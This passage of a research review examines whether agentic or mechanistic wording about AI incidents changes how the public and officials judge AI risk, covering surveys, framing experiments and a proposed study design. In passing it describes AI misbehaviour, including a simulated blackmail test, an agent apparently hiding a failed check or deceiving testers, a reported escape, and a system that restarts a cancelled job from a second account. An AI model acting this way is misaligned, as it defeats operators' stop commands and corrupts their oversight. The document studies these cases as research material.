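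Search data point in the same direction. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after prominent scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose when the news covered deaths that families or reporters had linked to chatbots. They rose most in August 2025, after coverage of the death of a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The researchers warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement. The August coverage was about a child's death, which could explain the rise as much as the fact that the story was true.

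A hypothetical danger can move people more when they know of a similar real one. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, depicted something that had never happened, and Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing opinion and policy. They argue this was possible because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The Engagious script used a similar approach on a smaller scale, with Hugging Face as the precedent for a catastrophe.

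The Hugging Face attack is a weaker precedent than Hiroshima, which was itself a catastrophe. The attack was a security breach that people brought to an end, so some listeners may take it as a first sign of worse to come, while others may conclude that the safeguards eventually worked. Because a real incident also has a named culprit, the audience may decide that OpenAI was careless and think no differently about other companies' AI. Engagious recorded people's immediate horror but did not report whether it lasted.

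Simulations fall between real and hypothetical events. In the blackmail test in the Doomsday packet, for example, a real model produced the output, but the executive was fictional. A warning can present such a test as something an AI did or as something it might do, and audiences may not notice the difference. To test whether it matters that an event really happened, researchers would need to tell people the same story and vary only whether it is described as an actual break-in, a simulation or a possibility.

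The AI Policy Institute finished its June poll a month before the attack, so asking the same questions again would be an easy way to check whether national opinion has changed. Where people rank AI among the country's problems would be a better measure than support for an off switch, because it has much more room to rise. Support for an off switch started at 86%, and a change of less than about four points would be within the margin of error.

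## What do surveys and experiments show about officials' views of AI risk?

Officials who work on AI take seriously the risk of losing control of it, but no study has tested whether agentic descriptions contribute to their concern. The best recent evidence is a 2026 survey of 111 American national security practitioners, whose median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Earlier surveys found that local officials became much more supportive of regulation after ChatGPT was released. Two experiments on AI policy also included officials, but they compared types of risk and kinds of email.

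### Who answered the national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the 2026 survey between 30 April and 15 July. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an elite sample, meaning people who hold office or advise those who do. Of the 111 respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and National Security Council staff. The results don't separate current officials from former ones, so it is unclear how many respondents could act on their views today.

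About 32% of the 350 people the institute invited completed the survey. That is a reasonable rate for a questionnaire that takes 30 to 50 minutes, though the institute offered $150 for completing it. But the rate is little evidence of how well the respondents represent national security officials, because the institute found them through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who rarely think about AI, such as someone who buys ships for the navy, probably weren't invited.

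The Future of Life Institute supported the project. It also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) had already listed "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the project's subjects, and people who consider that scenario far-fetched may have been less willing to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue.

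### A one-in-three chance of losing control

The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology misstates this result in its own publicity. Its web page *AI and the Future of National Security* says that 33% of respondents expect the scenario to occur, but 33% is the median probability that respondents gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. With a median of 33%, at least half of them thought this was more likely not to happen.

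It's also unclear what respondents thought they were estimating. The web page describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report omits those words. A trading program that runs for an hour before its operators regain control of it would fit the report's description but not the web page's. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not include the questionnaire in their report, so readers can't check which version respondents saw.

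The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents took "loss of control" to mean something fairly mild. Only 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who gave 33% for loss of control within ten years and less than 5% for such a catastrophe must think that, if people do lose control, the chance of the catastrophe before 2050 is at most about 15% (5 divided by 33). That would be a surprisingly low estimate for an AI that nobody could ever bring back under control.

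Some of the written answers describe a gradual loss of oversight. One respondent worried about not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". In this scenario, officials lose control without any conflict with an AI, because they have handed over the work and forgotten how to do it. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 39% put "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" in their top three, while 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons.

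Other respondents argued that people can still manage systems "without volition". This is the survey's closest evidence that beliefs about an AI's mind affect how officials judge its danger. A respondent who thinks loss of control requires a machine with a will of its own might change their mind after reading an agentic account, or might dismiss it as confused. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how many people made the argument, and they used language models to help find themes in the written answers.

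### More risk than they would accept

The survey's most quoted result compares the risk of an AI catastrophe that respondents expected with the risk they thought society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate.

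That majority is 61% of 56 people, because only about half of the respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of the 56 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower one. According to the title of one chart, most experts put the risk *above* their limit, but only 45% did. Those who chose the same range could be on either side of their limit. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% would choose "one percent to under five percent" both times.

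Still, it is striking that a sizeable group of national security practitioners thinks the country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should accept. An official's estimate of the risk is also a poor guide to their policy views, because officials differ in how much risk they would accept. Among those who answered the question about limits, 35% would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Two officials who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree completely about what to do.

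In an optional section, 42 people, most of them cybersecurity experts, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Another 48% said it "depends entirely on implementation". The report's opening discussion presents this result as the view of respondents in general.

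### The pressure to deploy

Respondents did not clearly favour slowing down. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. The report's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but the two sides differ by only about three people. Strong preferences favoured safety more clearly, with 12% of respondents "strongly" prioritising safety and only 2% speed.

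Many of the same people thought the government was too slow. They cited the speed of the country's response more often than any other gap in its defences against AI threats (59%). In roughly a quarter of the written answers about what holds back military use of AI, respondents blamed slow and outdated procurement. One complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control".

But they were wary of giving AI more freedom to act. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind usually meant in warnings about loss of control. Almost all (96%) said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their highest-ranked concern about the military use of AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage.

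These views put them somewhat at odds with official policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat". An official who prefers caution may still approve a system because a superior wants it or China might build one first. The survey can't show how often that happens, because it asked respondents what balance they preferred.

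### Did the survey describe AI as an agent?

Several questions seem to have used agentic grammar. In the report's wording, AI "operates" outside human control, a system "exceeded" its intended scope, and AI systems "autonomously" generate influence campaigns. None of the questions appears to have used mental vocabulary such as "wants" or "deceives". Other questions described people as acting, such as the item about humans ceding agency.

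Comparing these items does not show whether agentic wording alarms officials, because the items describe different dangers. All respondents also saw the same questions, with the answer options in the same order, so there is no comparison group.

The report uses more agentic language than its survey questions did. The heading above the result on regaining control refers to "a rogue cyber AI", although the question was about a system exceeding its scope. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write that AI could "scheme and deceive human operators" when they discuss incidents that became public after the survey closed, including the Hugging Face break-in. Respondents answered before they could have read any of this, so their answers are a useful baseline. Repeating the survey would show whether news of a real escape changed practitioners' estimates.

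### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The first wave, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents. The second, in spring 2023, about six months after the release, had 504.

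| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

An 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be sampling noise. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences. Prominent scientists were also warning about extinction in 2023, and officials could have been responding to those warnings, to ChatGPT or to the general attention AI was getting. Some officials may have begun to see AI as more capable of acting by itself, but the headline results don't measure that.

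The officials worried most about social harms. Between 2025 and 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected worse data security. On jobs, 48% expected AI to reduce the number in their community and 17% expected it to increase the number. These are mostly things that governments, companies and criminals do with AI. Loss of control is not among the paper's key findings.

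Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. A message that makes a Republican official more worried may therefore affect policy less than the same message to a Democrat. It may also affect policy more, because Republicans had more room to increase their support for regulation, and their support did increase more. Perceived risk predicted the public's policy views in the AIMS survey, but it evidently can't explain the difference between the parties among officials.

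Local officials also differ greatly from the national security practitioners. 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. They are closer to the general public in this respect. Their 2023 answers also predate today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of how quickly officials can change their minds than of what officials think today.

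### Disinformation, job loss and child safety

For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 AI experts and government officials in the EU and the US about what influences support for regulation. She then ran a survey experiment with 1,310 other people, randomly assigning them to read about disinformation, job loss or online child safety.

Disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes towards regulation more than liberals'. Liberals were more supportive of regulation overall, so their support may have had less room to grow. Political affiliation, gender and familiarity with AI all strongly predicted support.

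The experiment's participants included policymakers, their advisers, regulators and lobbyists, but also academics and the general public, and the abstract gives only the combined total. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Kulani Abendroth-Dias* profile page lists her 2024 thesis on the same data with "Public Attitudes" in its title, which suggests that members of the public made up much of the sample. Unless the results for officials appear separately, the experiment can't show whether officials respond to descriptions of risk in the same way as everyone else.

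It was also a content manipulation, since the three risks are different harms, and none of them involves an AI escaping human control.

### Seven thousand emails

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on officials and AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails inviting the legislator to a webinar on AI policy.

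The emails combined three approaches with two themes. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, the control, only introduced the think tank. The theme was either economic and technological competition or the social and ethical effects of AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories: growing competition between the US and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

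The stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and the expert information raised it by 28%. These increases are relative, so if, hypothetically, 100 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control emails, about 134 would have engaged with the stories and 128 with the expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories were as effective as expertise, and found that the ethical theme engaged legislators as much as the economic one.

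"Engagement" meant clicking a link in the email, or registering for or attending the webinar. This is a good measure of attention, which matters because legislators learn nothing from an email they delete. It also captures real behaviour at work rather than answers to a questionnaire. But it doesn't measure how dangerous anyone thinks AI is or whether they support a bill. A legislator could click because the story alarmed her, because she wanted to rebut it, or because she wanted to attend a webinar. The emails went to legislative offices, so an assistant may have clicked instead.

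Research on other subjects shows that stories can get attention without winning support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes email trials about substance use in which a story about the sender's own experience led to more clicks on a fact sheet. A story about somebody else did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. The story of Robert Williams's arrest was also about somebody else, which may be one reason the AI stories did no better than plain information.

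Researchers can measure legislators' positions directly. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern US state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four at random to see whether a briefing changed a legislator's position on the bill. The same method could compare the effects of two descriptions of one AI incident, although it requires far more work per person than an email.

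A story also need not be agentic. An account of Williams's arrest could present the software as the actor ("the algorithm picked out the wrong man") or the police ("officers arrested a man because of a faulty match"). Expert information can be just as agentic as a story, as when a technical report describes a model that conceals its reasoning. So even if stories had clearly been more effective than expert information, this would not have shown that legislators respond to agentic language.

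### What researchers have varied

The four studies of officials' views on AI differ in both what they changed and what they measured.

| Study | Officials who took part | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners, 87% with government service | Nothing | Forecasts, concerns and policy preferences |
| Hatz and colleagues | 524 and 504 local elected officials | Nothing, but they repeated the survey after a year | Expected impacts and support for regulation |
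| Abendroth-Dias | An unspecified share of 1,310 people | The type of risk | Support for regulation |
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Story, expert information or neither, and the theme | Clicks, and webinar registration and attendance |

Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists at least one further experiment, presented at a conference in 2025, on how members of South Korea's National Assembly think AI should be governed. It was a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between options whose features vary at random. Judging by its title, it compared ways of governing AI, not ways of describing it.

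None of these studies gave officials an agentic and a mechanistic description of the same AI behaviour and compared their reactions.

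## Can findings from the public be applied to expert officials?

Findings from the public are a reasonable first guess about how officials would respond. When researchers have run the same political experiments on both groups, they have usually found no detectable difference in the effects. But nobody has compared how the two groups react to agentic descriptions of AI, and the few studies of whether technical knowledge makes people less sensitive to wording have had conflicting results.

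For the findings to apply to officials, descriptions must affect officials and the public similarly, but the two groups don't need to hold the same opinions. An official might think loss of control far more likely than the average voter does, and an agentic description could still raise both estimates by the same amount.

### The same experiments on elites and citizens

The best evidence that effects carry over comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who in 2022 combined the results of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. According to *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022), Kertzer took the average effect on elites in each comparison and subtracted the average effect on citizens. For example, if a message raised support for a policy by 8 points among legislators and 5 points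 among voters, the difference would be 3 points.

Kertzer made 162 such comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz report that only 19 of the differences (11.7%) were statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests. Kertzer also found that elites and citizens held similar foreign policy attitudes once he controlled for demographic characteristics. Some apparent effects of holding office may therefore come from demographic differences between officials and the public. A study of AI risk could account for this fairly easily by comparing officials with members of the public who have similar characteristics.

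The other 143 comparisons don't show that the effects were the same, because experiments on elites are usually small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description of AI raises perceived risk by 0.28 standard deviations among the public and has no effect on officials. If researchers test it on 1,000 citizens and 100 officials, with half of each group reading each version, they will find a significant difference between the two effects only about 27% of the time. Correcting for multiple tests would lower that chance further.

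Kertzer's comparison also predates ChatGPT and concerns political decisions in general. It is some evidence against the idea that officials are fundamentally different from other readers, but it doesn't show how they react to agentic or mechanistic descriptions of AI risk.

### Overconfident officials

Officials and the public also make some of the same mistakes when they judge uncertain claims. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending four advanced military education programmes, including the US National War College. The officials estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

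When officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true only 57% of the time. Friedman scored each estimate by squaring its distance from 1 if the statement was true, or from 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280. Officials had some idea which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them. In one comparison, 775 members of the public took the same survey as a National War College class and were about as overconfident.

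Another part of the study comes close to testing how officials react to wording, which the overconfidence results don't do. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 pairs. Officials tended to judge a claim more likely when they were asked about it than when they were asked about its opposite.

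An agentic description also makes a claim about what happened. An official asked how likely it is that an agent deliberately hid a failed check might give a figure that, added to her figures for innocent explanations, comes to more than 100%. Friedman recommends considering several explanations together, which in the database test would mean dividing 100% between a simple error, a habit that training had rewarded, and a deliberate attempt to mislead. These explanations can overlap, so the options would need careful definition. The same problem affects any forecast where people are asked about only one outcome, including the national security practitioners' 33% for loss of control.

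Overconfidence was also fairly easy to reduce. A random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been too certain. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't read this (lower is better). Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, but the result suggests that officials' habits can change. A short warning about how wording can imply intent might also help them, though nobody has tested one.

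These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman treats them as evidence of officials' intuitions. Real decisions get more thought.

### Does technical knowledge weaken the effect of wording?

Officials who specialise in AI know more about it than most people in online experiments, so a writer's choice of verbs may have little effect on their views. Studies of AI chatbots provide only weak evidence on this. Petersen and Almor's result for experienced users rests on a doubtful analysis, and the financial-adviser experiment gave mixed results for people who said they knew about finance. Two experiments with industrial robots address the question more directly.

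Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, studied production workers in Germany who had never worked with a robot. The robot was a "cobot", built to work beside people without a safety barrier. Kopp (2022), in *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, his doctoral thesis, gives the texts in full. These are some of the differences, in translation:

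| Human-like version | Machine-like version |
|---|---|
| Paul would notice a collision at once and stop. | The robot's sensors would detect a collision at once and stop the UR-5. |
| Paul can learn and keeps developing. | The programmed logic is self-learning and keeps developing. |
| Paul needs only one rest day a year, to get him fit again. | The UR-5 needs only one day of maintenance a year. |

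Apart from the name, this is close to a comparison of agentic and mechanistic wording, since each pair reports roughly the same fact. A second text described the workers' relationship with the robot. In the cooperative version, the robot would support them with tasks where it was useful, while in the competitive version it would take over tasks at which they were inferior to it. The competitive version also included a statement that other workers had felt pressured by the robot's speed, so the two versions differed in content as well as wording.

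Of the 256 workers who qualified, 60 failed questions about what they had read. After dropouts and checks for careless answers, 145 remained. They rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale before and after reading. A control group read about just-in-time production instead.

The wording changed how humanlike the robot seemed, but the humanlike version raised trust only when workers saw their relationship with the robot as cooperative. Kopp and colleagues suggest that people react differently to the prospect of being replaced by a machine than by something more like a person. The result is fragile because the five groups averaged 29 people each. Still, it shows that wording can affect trust when people know little about a machine and expect to work with it.

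In the second experiment, which Kopp reports in his thesis, the wording had no significant effect on how participants saw the robot. The participants this time were students, who read about the robot and then built a gearbox with it in a laboratory. They differed markedly from the workers in their attitudes to robots and their knowledge of them. Reading about the robot did not raise their trust in it, but working with it raised their trust a lot.

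These results don't show that the students' knowledge protected them, because the students differed from the workers in other ways. The workers filled in an online survey about an imagined robot, while the students used a real one in a laboratory. The students also had no factory job for the robot to take. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the result. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would need to give experienced and inexperienced people the same text in the same setting.

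Kopp's explanation is that people who don't know whether to treat a robot as a tool or a colleague use the description to decide, while people who have already decided don't need it. Experts know more about language models than the public does, but they haven't settled whether "the model lied" is literally true, so the wording might influence them too.

*Linguistic Framing of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no sign that expertise protects people from the effects of wording. Participants read descriptions of AI products that presented the AI as supporting people, deciding or taking control. All groups, including experts, trusted the "supporting" version more. Expertise had less influence on whether participants accepted a product than the description or the type of product did. But a product that supports a decision does something different from one that makes it, so the experts may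 have been responding, with good reason, to the content of the descriptions.

Researchers also cannot rely on experts to report whether wording affects them. In interviews and workshops before his experiments, people in manufacturing firms told Kopp that humanlike qualities were irrelevant to industrial robots, but their own language suggested that they were humanising the machines.

### Knowing AI and knowing adversaries

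Expertise in AI and expertise in security could have opposite effects on how officials respond to agentic descriptions. A machine-learning engineer who reads that an agent "deceived" its testers may think of how training could produce false reports. An intelligence officer is trained to reason about what adversaries want and how they conceal it, so she may take the same word to imply a plan, a target and a purpose. The word could therefore alarm her more than it alarms the engineer or an ordinary reader.

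It could also make her more sceptical. Someone who deals with deception professionally may ask what the agent knew, what it gained and whether an accident would have left the same traces. Both reactions are hypotheses that none of the studies of officials and AI tested.

History suggests that people with experience of adversaries can still see the wrong purpose in ambiguous evidence. Friedman gives the example of the US analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Other evidence pointed to conventional rockets, which turned out to be the tubes' real purpose. The analysts had focused on a single explanation, which happened to be the threatening one.

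Whether expertise weakens or strengthens the effect of wording matters because most of the effects found in the public are small or null. If expertise always weakens the effect, officials should respond even less than the public does, and there is little to worry about. But if a security background strengthens it, agentic wording could affect officials even though it barely affects the public. If engineers and intelligence officers respond in opposite directions, an average across all officials might hide this.

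### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

An early test found that machine-learning experts disliked some of the material that people in AI safety most admired. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductory readings and talks to about 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at major machine-learning conferences. The researchers all went through the items in the same order and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

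The researchers' favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change as they grow. A talk by Gates about researchers' views of AI came second, Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, researchers asked for evidence and for work by other AI researchers, and some disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear.

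Cotra's essay is the source of the analogy about a child hiring an adult in the article that seemed to worry general readers in Wilson's pilot study. The two lowest-ranked items both present AI as something that might pursue its own aims. These findings might suggest, but do not show, that experts reject agentic descriptions that work on the public.

But they were also among the most direct about catastrophe. A commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so they contain less to dispute. The subject can't be the whole explanation, because Gates's talk dealt with existential risk at length and still did well. But the researchers probably knew that Gates was running the survey.

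Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether the readings changed the researchers' minds. Someone can enjoy an essay because it confirms what they already think, or dislike one because it leaves them worried. The study had only 28 participants, and its eight readings differed in author, length, argument and style, so it is useful mainly as a warning that writers are poor judges of what experts will like. Officials may share machine-learning researchers' technical knowledge, but unlike the researchers, they have to decide what a government should do.

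### Reading one text and hearing a briefing

In most of the public experiments, a paid participant reads a text alone and responds immediately. An official is more likely to hear a briefing, ask questions, consult staff and then be held accountable for the decision. Each of these steps could weaken the effect of the wording.

Officials can ask questions, but this helps them more with correcting a claim than with discovering an omission. In the database test, an official who hears that "the agent lied" can ask how anyone knows that it had registered the failed check. One who hears that the system "produced a report with an incorrect status" can ask whether the problem came back after the testers tightened the check. The answer would tell her about the second and third runs, but nothing in the description prompts her to ask.

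Making a decision is also different from answering a survey. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing, which is broader than wording because it can also change which facts or arguments a text stresses. Framing had medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on their behaviour. If officials are similar, a briefing that describes an AI system in agentic terms might make them more uneasy about the system without changing whether they approve it.

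There are reasons not to rely too heavily on procedure, though. First impressions tend to anchor later judgements, and officials under time pressure may have little else to go on. Friedman cites work by Kertzer and colleagues in which individual biases persisted in groups. Groups with varied views can correct their members' errors, but discussion among people with similar views can push them towards a more extreme position. For example, a team that has already decided the agent is scheming may become more certain after discussing it.

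Conversation can apparently have lasting effects on experts, too. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, and *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* reports that five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This result is self-reported, has no comparison group, and doesn't show which part of the conversation mattered. But interviews and briefings both allow objections and replies, so experiments with a single text could underestimate the effect of a good briefing.

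### How many officials would a study need?

Most surveys of officials are too small to detect effects like those in the Corion experiments. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.28, as in the first Corion experiment, takes about 200 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.11, as in the last, takes about 1,300. Because the formula divides by the square of d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

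The same formula gives the smallest effect that a study could reliably detect if its participants were split into two equal groups:

| Sample | People | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners surveyed in 2026 | 111 | 0.53 |
| Local officials surveyed in 2023 | 504 | 0.25 |
| Officials in Friedman's study | 1,894 | 0.13 |

An effect of 0.53 is as large as the effect of the wording "toppled the candle" on how much people blamed Mrs. Smith, a human. No experiment on AI wording gives reason to expect such a large effect on perceived risk.

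A small study can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. Suppose agentic wording raises officials' perceived risk by 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with 111 people would have only about a 12% chance of detecting this. An estimate would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so any significant increase the study reported would be at least two and a half times the true effect.

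Researchers could detect smaller effects by having each official read about two incidents, one in agentic and one in mechanistic language, with the wording assigned to the incidents at random. People who are generally worried about AI will tend to give high ratings to both, and comparing each person's two answers removes that variation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, which is an assumption, the experiment needs only a quarter as many people as one where each official reads a single description. With the 111 practitioners, researchers could then detect an effect of about 0.27 instead of 0.53, and 350 officials would be enough for an effect of 0.15. The first description may influence how people read the second, so the order would have to vary as well.

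### A feasible study of officials

Researchers could find enough officials through military education programmes, as Friedman did. The programmes made his survey part of their courses in exchange for individual feedback, and participation exceeded 90% in most classes. His 19 classes averaged about 100 officials each, so four classes of that size would supply the 350 that a two-incident experiment needs. Few of these officials would be AI specialists, so the researchers would have to recruit specialists separately, perhaps through the networks used to recruit the 111 practitioners.

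The database test could be one of the incidents. The other might involve a system that restarts a job after its operators cancel it. Both versions of each briefing would have to report the same events in the same order:

> **Agentic:** The agent ignored the order to stop. It wanted to finish the job, so it restarted the job from a second account.
>
> **Mechanistic:** Training had rewarded completed jobs. After the operators entered the stop command, the system issued commands that restarted the job from a second account.

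Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, because "wanted to finish" and "training had rewarded completed jobs" are different explanations. The researchers could put the sentence about training in both versions, or test beforehand whether readers learn the same facts from each.

After each briefing, officials would answer comprehension questions about what happened, how many times it happened, and what information the system had. Their answers would show whether the two versions had led them to believe different facts, such as whether the system had registered the order.

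Next, half the officials would estimate the chance that the system will get round a new safeguard, and the other half would estimate the chance that the safeguard will work, because Friedman's results suggest that people overrate whichever outcome the question names. These predictions matter more than general ratings of danger, since they show whether a description helps officials anticipate what a system will do. If the incidents were based on real tests, the researchers could check the predictions against what happened on the next run.

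Finally, officials would choose what to do. They might approve the system, approve it only if a person signs off on each report, order another test or cancel the purchase. Each option would have a stated cost. This choice is closer to their work than a question about banning sentient AI. If about half of them would approve the system in some form, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would mean a change of 7 or 8 percentage points.

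A second stage could test the effect of the setting. Officials would question a briefer who answers from a fixed sheet of facts, discuss the incident in small groups, and then make their predictions and choices again. If a difference between the versions then disappeared, experiments with a single text would overstate how much wording influences officials. This stage would need more people than the first because everyone in a group would have to read the same versions, and their answers after the discussion would not be independent.

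Members of the public should read the same briefings as the officials during the same weeks, as in the experiments Kertzer compared. If wording had an effect of 0.15 on the public and none on officials, the study would need about 420 officials and 2,000 members of the public to detect the difference, again assuming that each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5. The researchers should measure knowledge of AI with test questions and record security experience separately, so that engineers and intelligence officers aren't grouped together as "experts".
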